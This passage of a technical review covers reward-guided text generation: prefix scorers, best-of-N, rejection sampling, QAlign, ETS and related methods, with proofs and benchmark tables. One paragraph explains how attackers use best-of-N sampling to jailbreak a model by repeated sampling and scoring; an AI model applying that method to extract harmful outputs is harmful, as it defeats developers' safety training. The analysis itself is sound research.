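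Even where Lemma 2 holds, two prefixes can have the same win probability but different values. In the earlier comparison, one prefix always earns 1 and the other earns 0 or 2, and each beats the other half the time. Lemma 2 therefore gives them equal scores, although the tilted target favours the second.

Theorem 3 states the mismatch in terms of whole distributions. Let $\pi_t$ be the optimum of the RLHF objective if prefixes of length $t$ were the finished responses and $r$ their reward. Sampling with the new scores then gives

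$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \frac{\pi_{t}(y_{1:t} \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_{<t} \mid x)}.$$

The numerator and denominator come from two different RLHF policies. In a single distribution, the probability of a prefix equals the total probability of its one-token extensions. For that to hold here, $e^{r/\beta}$ for a prefix must equal the base model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the one-token extensions, up to a constant that depends only on length. Prefix values satisfy this condition (in the two-token example, 5 and 1 average to 3), but the loss on prefixes does not enforce it.

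Rashid and colleagues accept this to keep their method practical, since the exact alternative requires summing over all continuations. They also argue that none of the policies for different lengths is better than the others. That argument is weak when feedback covers finished responses, because only the policy for full-length responses optimises that feedback.

The table compares the prefix scores discussed so far on the two-token example, with β = 1 and a correct reward for the second token. The row for inherited labels assumes perfect training on responses from the base model.

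| Score used to choose the first token | Starts with a | Produces ab |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone, for both tokens | 50% | 25% |
| Zero for every prefix | 50% | 45% |
| b scored 3 points above a | 5% | 4% |
| Inherited labels (Lemma 2) | 70% | 63% |
| Average final reward | 75% | 67.5% |
| Soft value | 83% | 75% |

Inherited labels recover more than half of the loss caused by zero prefix scores, although they do not reproduce the target.

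### Results against ARGS and trained models

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on Reddit post summaries (TL;DR), HH-RLHF dialogue and general instructions from UltraFeedback. They judged the outputs with a separate reward model trained on full responses, which avoids the circular evaluation in *ARGS*. Controlled decoding, one of the baselines, learns its prefix scorer from the base model's rollouts. The table gives average rewards over 100 prompts, and these averages are comparable only within a column.

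| Method | TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not run | not run |

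PARGS did best on summaries, where it came close to PPO without changing the language model's weights. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of ARGS 73% of the time and to those of PPO 56% of the time. On dialogue, its lead over ARGS was well within the margin of error (p = 0.46), and GPT-4 preferred its responses in 49% of cases, with 11% ties. DPO and best-of-10 both did better than PARGS on dialogue. On UltraFeedback, PARGS narrowly beat ARGS (p = 0.04) but did much worse than best-of-10.

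ARGS and greedy PARGS choose tokens in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of training on prefixes. That training helped on summaries and perhaps on UltraFeedback, but made no difference on dialogue. ARGS also scored higher than top-k sampling on all three tasks, which suggests that its prefix scores are not arbitrary, although some of the gain may come from greedy selection. In English-to-German translation, ARGS scored 29.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 31.7 for plain greedy decoding and 33.2 for greedy PARGS. Each figure has an error of more than 3 points, so that ranking is uncertain.

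Scoring ten candidates per token can add relatively little computation if the reward model is small compared with the base model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that the DeBERTa reward model added 0.47 times the base model's computation for Llama 2 7B, but 4.3 times for the much smaller GPT-2 Large. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the base model's computation.

They also checked whether an ordinary reward model agrees with people about prefixes. Two people compared pairs of Reddit summaries, some complete and some cut at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and chose the more promising one. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on complete summaries but only 50%, 43% and 50% on the three shorter lengths. The sample is too small to show whether the reward model was guessing on the cut summaries. There were only ten pairs at each length, and the researchers dropped ties. Five agreements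 out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### How much signal ordinary reward models carry

Theorem 1 describes the worst case that the loss permits. A real network may behave much better, because it uses the same weights for texts of every length and its training data include short responses that resemble the openings of longer ones. For example, a refusal in the first sentence probably gets a similar score whether or not more text follows.

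Speculative Rejection depends on such regularities. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. The system starts many more responses than a graphics processor (GPU) could finish at once. When the GPU's memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses and the system discards the lowest-scoring fixed fraction. The rest continue until memory runs short again. The system returns the finished response with the highest reward.

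In one example, they sampled 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a question about how to steal money from a bank account, and scored each response after 256 tokens and at the end. The response with the highest final reward, 8.19, had scored 2.92 at 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the best response. That threshold is known only in hindsight, so the algorithm drops a fixed fraction of the responses instead. With one pairing of models, the algorithm reached a reward on a single GPU that best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. With a different reward model and half of the responses dropped each round, its outputs had an average win rate of 66% against best-of-120, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 63% for best-of-3840.

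Discarding poor candidates is easier than choosing tokens. The candidates have usually diverged for many tokens, and a mistake matters only if it removes all the good ones. To choose a token, ARGS has to rank prefixes that differ in one token, and an error affects everything that follows.

Several papers measure the correlation between partial and final scores. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) used a DeBERTa reward model to score responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts after each block of 32 tokens. Between the first block and the third, the Pearson correlation with the final score rose from 0.51 to 0.97, and Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used five responses to each UltraFeedback instruction and found a correlation of 0.81 between ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens and for the full response. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning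 via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that scores after 32 to 64 tokens predict final scores well in mathematics, but it uses process reward models, not ordinary ones.

These figures make the scores look more useful for guidance than they are. After three blocks, Quamar and colleagues compare the first 96 tokens with a response of at most 128, so the two texts are mostly the same. In *InCo-DPO*, a response shorter than 100 tokens counts as its own prefix, so its two scores match perfectly. Pooling responses to different prompts can also raise a correlation, because a prompt that gets low scores whatever the response will get them for both unfinished and finished responses. Sun and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate correlation for each of 100 prompts. They report that these correlations are positive and expect their strength to vary between prompts.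 The correlation is weakest early in the response, where candidates' scores differ most and guidance therefore has the most to choose between. Quamar and colleagues found that the variance of scores among candidates fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second.

The least favourable evidence comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). Nikulkov trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tested whether their scores could identify the preferred response in a pair. The scores were right 84–94% of the time at the last token but only 48–60% of the time halfway through the responses, where just the two largest models reached 60%. Nikulkov also trained a model of the largest size to give meaningful scores at earlier tokens, and it reached 88.9% from the same first halves. This shows that the first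 halves contained the information needed, but ordinary training did not make the scores reflect it.

The two kinds of result are hard to reconcile fully. Nikulkov measured agreement with preference labels, while the correlations measure agreement with the reward model's own final score. Input format may also matter. Some systems add an end-of-response marker to the cut text, which makes it look like a short finished response. Others read the score at a token whose output was never used in training. A reward model's accuracy on finished responses does not reveal these differences, so each reward model needs its own test on unfinished ones.

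### Comparing prefix scores with rollouts

A correlation with the final score of the same response is hard to interpret because each prefix has only one ending. A low value may mean that the scorer is poor, or that the response could still turn out well or badly. Sampling several rollouts from each prefix separates the two. Kazemnejad and colleagues used such averages to judge reasoning steps during training, and the same method works on a frozen model:

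1. Take about 50 prompts from the intended use. For each one, sample eight prefixes from the base model at each of several lengths, such as 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens.
2. Score every prefix exactly as the decoder would, including any end marker.
3. Sample 16 rollouts from each prefix with the base model's normal settings, score the finished responses and average their rewards.
4. For each prompt and length separately, compute the rank correlation between the prefix scores and these averages. Then average the correlations over prompts.

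With four lengths, this takes 25,600 rollouts. The prefixes should differ in the same way as the planned method's candidates. For early rejection, they should come from separately sampled responses. For token-level guidance, the eight prefixes should be identical except for the last token, and for block-level guidance, they should be identical except for the last block. A single token usually makes little difference, so the token-level test needs more rollouts.

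The average of a few rollouts is itself noisy, which limits the correlation that even a perfect scorer can reach. If $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the true average reward across prefixes, $s_w$ the standard deviation of rewards among rollouts from one prefix, and $K$ the number of rollouts, the limit for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{s_b^2 + s_w^2/K}}.$$

With $s_b = 1$ and $s_w = 2$, a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of 0.45 with one rollout, 0.71 with four and 0.89 with sixteen. The correlation of 0.51 that Quamar and colleagues found after the first block could therefore come from a good scorer scoring responses whose outcomes were still undecided.

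The natural first comparison is with the average final reward, which Nikulkov wants a prefix score to predict. For the tilted target, the same rollouts give an estimate of the soft value, though at small β this may need far more than 16 of them. If a method adds the score to log-probabilities, as ARGS does, the score also needs the right scale. If the prefix score rises by 3 when the soft value rises by 1, the adjustment to the log-probabilities is three times too large even when the score ranks prefixes perfectly, so $w$ should be a third as large.

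A scorer that ranks separate responses well at 128 tokens but fails on single-token differences may still be useful for early rejection. One that fails at every length should not guide generation, however accurate it is on finished responses. A scorer that passes on prefixes from the base model can still fail in use, because guided decoding favors prefixes with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on prefixes from the guided system checks for this. If these prefixes score higher than the base model's but their rollouts do not have a higher average reward, the guidance is exploiting errors in the prefix score.

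## Choosing among finished responses

Methods that evaluate only finished responses don't need prefix scores. They run the reward model or the pass/fail check only on the kind of text it was made for, but they have to generate more responses.

### Best-of-N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) analyses the standard form of best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N independent samples. Because the samples are independent, a system with enough hardware can generate them all at once, so the user waits only as long as the longest response takes.

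In the two-token example, the base model writes the high-scoring response ab a quarter of the time. Best-of-N returns ab if at least one of the N samples is ab, which happens with probability $1 - (3/4)^N$, or 76% for N = 5 and 99% for N = 16. The tilted target at β = 1 produces ab 75% of the time, about as often as best-of-5.

N therefore plays a role similar to β's, but best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. Suppose ab scored 0.1 above the other responses instead of 2.2. The tilted target would then give it a probability of only 27%, while best-of-16 would still return it 99% of the time. Ignoring size is a drawback when small differences in a reward model's scores are mostly noise.

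The distance between best-of-N and the base model has a simple limit. For any response, let $u$ be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, and has density $N u^{N-1}$ for the best of N. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the result is

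$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $\pi^{(N)}$ is the distribution of the returned response. The limit is 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at N = 16 and 5.93 at N = 1,024.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers state as an equality, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, two responses are equally likely and one is better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The divergence also levels off with a pass/fail check, because once a passing response is almost certain to be among the samples, further samples change almost nothing. For long texts with distinct rewards, the formula is nearly exact. If no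 response has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is less than 0.0005 when N = 16 and δ is one in a million.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a fresh sample from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, because the fresh sample is as likely as any of the other N to be the best. For N = 16, the limit is 94%. This win rate is based on the reward model's scores, and human judges may disagree with them.

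Best-of-N gets a good reward for how far it diverges from the original model. If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations. A tilted target with the same divergence, 1.84 nats, raises it by 1.92, the most possible at that divergence.

### Rejection sampling

Someone who wants the tilted target itself, at a chosen β, can use rejection sampling:

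1. Sample a finished response from the base model and score it.
2. Accept it with a probability of $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by the largest value that $e^{r/\beta}$ can take.
3. Return the response after an acceptance, and otherwise go back to step 1.

In the two-token example, the sampler always accepts ab and accepts each of the other responses one time in nine. It accepts 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3 of all samples, so it needs three on average to accept one. Three quarters of the accepted samples are ab, as the target requires. The response-level coverage, which is the largest ratio of target to base probability over whole responses, is also three here (3/4 divided by 1/4). The average number of samples always equals this coverage when the sampler uses the true maximum. With a pass/fail check, the method samples until a response passes.

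A reward model usually has no known maximum, so Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that first estimates the normalising constant $Z$ from a batch of samples. It then accepts each new sample with probability $e^{r/\beta}/(M Z)$, capped at 1, where $M$ is a threshold the user chooses. If it accepts nothing in a second batch of the same size, it returns an ordinary sample. In the two-token example, with $M$ set to four times the coverage, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% takes about 300 samples on average instead of three. The user also has to guess the coverage, which differs between prompts. If $M$ is too small, the cap makes the highest-scoring responses rarer than they should be.

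### Rewriting one response with QAlign

Rejection sampling throws away everything about a rejected response, even if only its last sentence was bad. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe QAlign, which keeps the beginning of a response and rewrites the rest:

1. Sample a first response from the base model and score it.
2. Pick a random position in the current response, keep the tokens before it, and let the base model write a new ending.
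3. Score the result, and let it replace the current response with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta} \cdot \frac{|y_{\text{old}}|}{|y_{\text{new}}|}\right\},$$

where $|y|$ is the length in tokens.

4. Record the current response, whether or not it changed, and return to step 2.

A new response always replaces a lower-scoring one of the same length. At β = 1, it also has a 37% chance of replacing one that scores one point higher and a 5% chance of replacing one that scores three points higher.

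This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds a sequence of samples in which each depends only on the one before. The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm and ensures that, in the long run, each response's frequency in the sequence matches its probability under the target distribution. The rule normally requires the probability of each response under the target and the probability of proposing each move. In QAlign, the base model's probability of the new ending appears in both and cancels, as does $Z$. The ratio of lengths remains because the chance of picking a given position is higher in a short response than in a long one. QAlign can therefore work with a model behind a commercial interface that doesn't return probabilities, as long as users can have the model continue a given text. Faria and Smith tested it only on open models.

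Each step rewrites half of the response on average, so generating 1,024 responses in sequence takes about half as many tokens as generating them independently. But the steps have to run one after another. If a full response takes ten seconds, 1,024 steps take almost an hour and a half, whereas best-of-1,024 could finish in little more than ten seconds on enough machines.

Early mistakes are also slow to disappear. In a response of 500 tokens, a step has a 2% chance of picking one of the first ten positions, and a new response written from there must be chosen over a current one whose ending has already been improved many times. The long-run guarantee does not establish how many steps a particular prompt needs.

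In their general test, Faria and Smith used TÜLU3-8B-SFT, an open model fine-tuned on instructions, with a reward model from the same family. They generated 1,024 responses per prompt with each method and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% |
| Majority vote weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ | 59.2% |
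| Majority vote, no reward model | 62.3% |
| QAlign, then majority vote | 67.1% |
| DPO-trained model, then majority vote | 65.6% |

Much of QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-N may come from voting. Faria and Smith took the most frequent answer in QAlign's sequence of responses or, on the instruction-following benchmark, the response that overlapped most with the others. Majority voting on plain samples, which does not use the reward model, beat best-of-N by 8.8 points. QAlign beat that plain majority vote by 4.8 points, which is the fairer comparison. Its lead over the DPO-trained model came mostly from the truthfulness benchmark, and the DPO-trained model was slightly ahead on three of the other four.

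Best-of-N did better when the reward model suited the task. With a reward model trained on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, it outperformed QAlign at medium budgets, until over-optimisation raised its error rate again. QAlign keeps β fixed, so more steps bring its samples closer to the same target, whereas increasing N in best-of-N changes the target. Faria and Smith derive an approximate conversion between N and β by matching the most likely reward under each method. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, best-of-16 corresponds to β ≈ 0.62σ and best-of-1,024 to β ≈ 0.32σ, so taking 64 times as many samples only about halves the equivalent β.

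### How many samples it takes

If a share $p$ of the base model's responses is acceptable, the chance that $N$ samples include at least one acceptable response is $1 - (1-p)^N$. Raising this chance to 95% takes 29 samples for $p$ = 10%, 299 for $p$ = 1%, and 2,995 for $p$ = 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, it takes about $3/p$ samples. For $p$ = 1%, a system that generates and checks responses one at a time, stopping at the first acceptable one or after 299, needs 95 samples on average.

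Attackers can also use best-of-N to jailbreak a model, that is, to get responses its developers trained it not to give. Beirami and colleagues mention work that does this. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time will very probably give at least one in 299 attempts, and the attacker needs only a way to score the answers to find it.

Acceptable responses can make up much less than 1% of samples, even for short texts. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for a one-sentence story without the letter e. Only 6 of 10,000 samples passed their check, which also rejected any response that ended before 32 tokens. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one acceptable story. A program could check for the letter after each token, so waiting for the finished story is wasteful here.

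Long responses make the problem worse when every part has to be right. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones are right. The chance that all are right is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0027%, so getting one success takes about 37,650 full responses on average, which contain almost 3.8 million steps. If the system could check each step perfectly as soon as the model wrote it, it could redraw only the wrong steps and would need an average of 100/0.9, or about 111, step draws.

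The comparison assumes a step check that never errs, and few real tasks have one. If the check instead accepts one in ten wrong steps, about 1.1% of the accepted steps are wrong, and only a third of the finished solutions are right throughout. If a reliable final check rejects the flawed solutions and the system starts again after each rejection, each success takes about 330 step draws, three times as many as with the perfect step check but far fewer than 3.8 million. A step check that wrongly rejected good steps or missed most errors would save less.

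The benefit of checking steps also depends strongly on the base model and the length of the task. The table shows the average number of full responses per success without step checks.

| Number of steps | Each step right 99% of the time | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 169 | 37,650 |

### A limit for every method that sees only final scores

The gap between full responses and steps reflects a general difference between response-level and step-level coverage. In the hundred-step example, the target contains only fully correct solutions, so its response-level coverage is 37,650. Its step-level coverage, the largest ratio of target to base probability for a single next step, is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Response-level coverage is so much larger because the ratios multiply along a response. If the target doubles the probability of the right choice at each of H steps,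 step-level coverage is 2 and response-level coverage is $2^H$.

This definition, from Rohatgi and colleagues, compares the two models' choices after the same prefix. The step-level coverage in Jia and colleagues' bound can be far larger because it also depends on how often each policy reaches that prefix.

With exact prefix values, a system can sample from the tilted target using a number of step draws roughly proportional to H times the step-level coverage. Without them, the computation needed depends on the response-level coverage. Proposition G.5 of Rohatgi and colleagues states that any algorithm with access only to base-model samples and final rewards needs a number of reward evaluations on the order of the response-level coverage to come close to the target on every problem with that coverage. In the worst case, therefore, no such method can do much better than rejection sampling.

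The proof uses a small set of good responses, and nothing reveals which ones they are. Responses are strings of H zeros and ones, and the base model chooses each digit with a fair coin. For a coverage limit of C, a random set of $10 \cdot 2^H/C$ strings gets a reward of 1, and all others get 0. With β set to 1/log C, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals C for a good string and 1 for a bad one. The good strings then make up at least 90% of the target but only 10/C of the base model's output.

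An algorithm that evaluates at most C/40 strings has at most a one-in-four chance of finding a good one, since C/40 × 10/C = 1/4. If it finds none, it has seen only zero rewards, so it must behave as it would on a problem where every string has a reward of 0. The target on that problem is the base model, which almost never produces a string from the hidden set. No single behaviour comes close to both targets, so the algorithm fails on at least one of the two problems. For C = 1,000,000, it needs more than 25,000 evaluations to avoid this. Yet step-level coverage never exceeds 2 in this construction, because the base model gives each digit a probability of one half.

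This limit applies to QAlign too. Keeping the first half of a string helps only if strings with the same beginning tend to have similar rewards, and here the good strings are scattered at random. Real text is usually easier to handle. Solutions that share a correct first half are more likely to be right than solutions chosen at random, and some scores have enough structure to make prefix values easy to compute, such as the earlier rule forbidding the token c. The proposition therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how much computation a particular task needs.

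In the hidden-set problem, a prefix scorer does not reduce the total number of evaluations, because computing useful prefix values requires first finding the good strings, which takes just as many evaluations. A learned scorer helps when what it learns from old prompts also holds for new ones.

### Forecasting the gain from more samples

A user can estimate how much a large N would help before generating that many responses. With a pass/fail check, the user can measure $p$ on some prompts and apply the formula above, but $p$ can be extremely small on difficult prompts, which makes it hard to measure (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025).

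Averaging over prompts can hide those the base model rarely solves. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the prompts and 0.01% of the time on the other half. With 59 samples per prompt, it solves nearly all of the easier prompts and almost none of the harder ones, or about half overall. Using the average success rate of about 5% would instead give an estimate of 95%.

For a reward model with continuous scores, Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, forecast the average reward of best-of-N from a much smaller pilot sample. They assume that the highest rewards follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, whatever the shape of the rest. The method takes the top few per cent of the pilot rewards, computes their mean and variance, and finds the normal distribution whose tail would have the same two values.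 If this distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the forecast is

$$\hat V_N = \mu + \sigma E(N),$$

where $E(N)$ is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. $E(N)$ is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 samples therefore adds 0.97σ, and the next 900 add only 0.73σ.

Li and colleagues illustrate the assumption with two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, using rewards for 5,000 completions of each. Most of each reward distribution was irregular, but the upper tail was close to that of a normal distribution. If the assumption holds, the main part of the forecast error is proportional to $\sqrt{\log N / m}$ for a pilot of $m$ samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The pilot cannot be very small, because the estimate uses only its upper tail. If the method uses the top 5%, a pilot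 of 100 provides five rewards.

A system can also use the forecasts to divide a sampling budget among prompts, giving more samples to those where the predicted reward rises fastest. But the forecasts predict the reward model's score, which can rise without the text getting better.

### When choosing among finished responses is enough

Whole-response selection works best for short outputs from a capable base model, because acceptable responses are then common enough to find. More samples help only if good responses score higher than bad ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that repeated sampling makes a correct solution more likely to be available, but does not ensure that the system selects it. *FUSE* (2026) notes that the quality of a verifier (a model or program that scores responses) can vary from one query to the next. It also notes that best-of-N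 schemes have been credited with a major part in leading models' gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so this simple method is not limited to easy tasks.

Formal languages offer some of the most reliable checks. *DRIFT* (2025) studies translating mathematical statements into a formal language. On the ProofNet benchmark, performance improved by 27.20% on average when the model had ten attempts at each problem instead of one, with any right attempt counting as a solution. *DRIFT* suggests capturing more of this improvement with a type checker, a program that tests whether a formal statement is well formed. This would remove malformed candidates, but it would not show whether a well-formed statement means the same as the original.

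A learned verifier can also save computation by deciding when to stop. The system in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) generates two answers, then generates more only if the verifier judges both to be wrong. With answers from Qwen3-32B, the system reached an accuracy of 0.77 on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used. The verifier could judge this larger model's answers even though it had only 8 billion parameters and was trained on the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model.

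A user who can only send prompts and receive finished text cannot change token probabilities, but can still run best-of-N or rejection sampling. Even with full access, choosing among finished responses can work better than guiding each token if the available scores for partial responses are poor. In tests by Rashid and colleagues, best-of-10 scored well above token-level guidance on dialogue and general instructions.

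Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about the reward model's error, best-of-N with a well-chosen N can achieve the best possible performance if response-level coverage is bounded. If only an average version of that coverage is bounded, their guarantee for best-of-N is weaker than the best possible one.

Anyone with a frozen model and a trustworthy check can test whether best-of-N is practical, using little compute, by drawing about 300 samples for each of a few typical prompts. If several samples pass, best-of-N will probably do, and the pass rate shows how large N should be. If none passes for a prompt, the true rate is probably below 1%, and selection alone will take a lot of compute for that prompt.

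## Training a score for unfinished responses

When good responses are rare, a system can avoid much of the computation used for sampling if it recognises promising and hopeless responses early. To do this, it needs a prefix scorer, which rates unfinished responses. Ordinary reward models are risky to use on unfinished text, so the system can instead compute prefix scores from rollouts during generation or use a model trained to predict them. Researchers disagree about what these scores should measure.

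### What a prefix is worth

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, base a proof on two prefixes. From prefix A, the base model goes on to a response with reward 6 half the time and to one with reward −6 the other half. From prefix B, it always reaches a reward of 4. Which prefix is better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Prefix A | Prefix B |
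|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 4 |
| Best completion | 6 | 4 |
| Soft value, β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 |
| Soft value, β = 10 | 1.70 | 4 |

Rashid and colleagues favour scoring a prefix by its best completion. They use the example to show that a scorer trained on average rewards can rank the opening of the best possible response below another prefix. They think a prefix's score should depend only on preferences between finished responses. Since guidance is supposed to improve on the base model, they see no reason to lower a prefix's score because the base model tends to continue it badly.

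The criticism of the average reward holds if guidance continues after the choice. The average gives the −6 ending its full weight, although a system that keeps steering can usually avoid it. At β = 1, sampling from the tilted target after A gives the reward of 6 more than 99.99% of the time. The average is the right measure for a system that steers a single choice and then lets the base model finish. Such a system would earn 0 on average from A and 4 from B.

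The objection to any dependence on the base model is weaker. Reinforcement learning often improves a policy using its own average rewards. Suppose the base model starts half its responses with A, which earn an average reward of 0, and half with B, which earn 4. Its overall average is 2, and always starting with B raises this to 4. The RLHF objective also penalises divergence from the base model, so a score that ignores the base model will generally miss the objective's optimum.

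Scoring an unfinished response by its best completion ignores how rarely the base model produces that completion. If the base model, continuing from A, earned a reward of 6 only once in a thousand attempts and −6 otherwise, the best completion's reward would still be 6. The soft value would be about 6 − β log 1000, which is −0.9 at β = 1 and 5.3 at β = 0.1. A rare good ending is therefore worth pursuing only when β is small enough to justify diverging from the base model. With the even odds of the original example, the preference switches from A to B as β rises past about 3.

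In open-ended text, the best completions of different prefixes may also be almost equally good. A model could correct a wrong first line and then answer perfectly, so the best completion after a wrong line would be nearly as good as the best one after a right line.

The soft value is the correct measure for the tilted target, while the average reward and the best completion err in opposite directions. In the two-token example, the target produces the high-scoring response "ab" 75% of the time. Guidance by average reward produced it 67.5% of the time. Guidance by the best completion would choose "a" as the first token 90% of the time and produce "ab" 81% of the time.

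### Rollouts during generation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, estimate the prefix value directly, without training a scorer. ETS divides the response into a few blocks and chooses each block as follows:

1. Sample M candidate blocks from the base model.
2. Let the base model complete each candidate K times, and score the finished responses.
3. Average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the K rollouts of each candidate.
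4. Pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its average.

The candidates come from the base model, so blocks that are more probable under that model already appear more often among them. This accounts for one factor in the tilted target's rule, and the averages supply the other. With a single block and β close to zero, ETS becomes best-of-N.

The method needs no training data and works with any score for finished responses. However, with ten candidates, three rollouts per candidate and eight blocks, it generates about 115 times as many tokens as a single response. Most rollouts can run in parallel, so the waiting time grows much less than the token count. Li and colleagues found that extra candidates helped more than extra rollouts, and they recommend three rollouts per candidate and four or eight blocks.

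Three rollouts give a rough estimate. For rewards between −D and D, the paper's bound on the error of an estimate from K rollouts is proportional to $e^{D/\beta}/\sqrt{K}$. With D = 1 and β = 0.1, the numerator is about 22,000, so no practical number of rollouts makes the bound informative. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

To save time, ETS can generate the rollouts with a smaller model. It then multiplies each $e^{r/\beta}$ by the continuation's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the smaller model. This correction keeps the estimate right on average, but small per-token differences compound. If the base model gives every token of a 100-token continuation 1.05 times the probability that the smaller model does, the ratio is about 131, and that rollout can dominate the estimate.

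Li and colleagues tested ETS on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and a set of difficult science questions. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-8B and the waiting time relative to plain generation.

| Method | Average accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 60.6% | 1× |
| Best-of-N | 66.3% | 5.2× |
| ETS | 69.3% | 7.4× |
| ETS, rollouts by a smaller model | 66.5% | 5.3× |
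| Model trained with GRPO | 66.0% | 1× |

ETS took more time than best-of-N, and when the times were almost equal, the version of ETS with the smaller model was barely ahead. The reward in these tests also came from the model's own answers, with 1 for each answer that matched the majority and 0 for the rest. The results are therefore weak evidence of how ETS would behave with a reward model trained on human preferences, which has errors that a search could exploit.

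### Learning from stored outcomes

A trained scorer moves the rollouts to an earlier stage, where many later prompts share their cost. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, is the simplest version for a pass/fail property such as whether a text is formal. A classifier reads every prefix of a labelled text and predicts the label of the whole text. If $c$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $p_t$ is the predicted chance of a pass after $t$ tokens, the loss for one text is

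$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c\log p_t + (1-c)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

If 30% of the training texts that begin with a given prefix pass, that prefix gets contradictory labels, and the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.3. During generation, FUDGE multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's prediction for the extended prefix.

For a pass/fail score, the prefix value equals the probability that the base model will go on to pass. A perfect classifier trained on the base model's own rollouts would therefore reproduce the tilted target. A classifier trained on texts by other writers predicts how often those writers would have passed, which may be quite different. Training is also harder when passes are rare. If the base model passes once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 rollouts contain only about ten successes.

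For a numerical reward, the natural loss is the squared difference between the prediction for a prefix and the reward of the finished response, and controlled decoding trains its scorer with this loss. The predictions converge to the average reward, so a perfectly trained scorer ranks B above A. Fitting the predictions to $e^{r/\beta}$ and taking β times the logarithm would give the soft value instead, but at small β a few high-scoring responses would dominate the loss.

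Value Augmented Sampling, a method by Han and colleagues (2024), also starts from the base model's responses and a reward model for finished text, but it trains the scorer by temporal-difference learning. The scorer's target for a prefix is its own prediction one token later, and only the last prediction has to match the actual reward. In its simplest form, the loss for one token is

$$\big(V(x,y_{1:t}) - V(x,y_{1:t+1})\big)^2,$$

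where training treats the later prediction as a fixed number. Over many rollouts from prefix A, the later predictions approach 6 and −6 equally often, so the prediction for A settles at 0. This is the same average that direct regression learns.

Learning from the next prediction lets the scorer share information across responses. If many responses pass through similar prefixes, the scorer can pool their outcomes there, which gives earlier prefixes a steadier target than the outcome of one response. But an error in a late prediction makes the target for the prediction before it wrong, and in a long response, information about the final reward has to pass back through hundreds of predictions.

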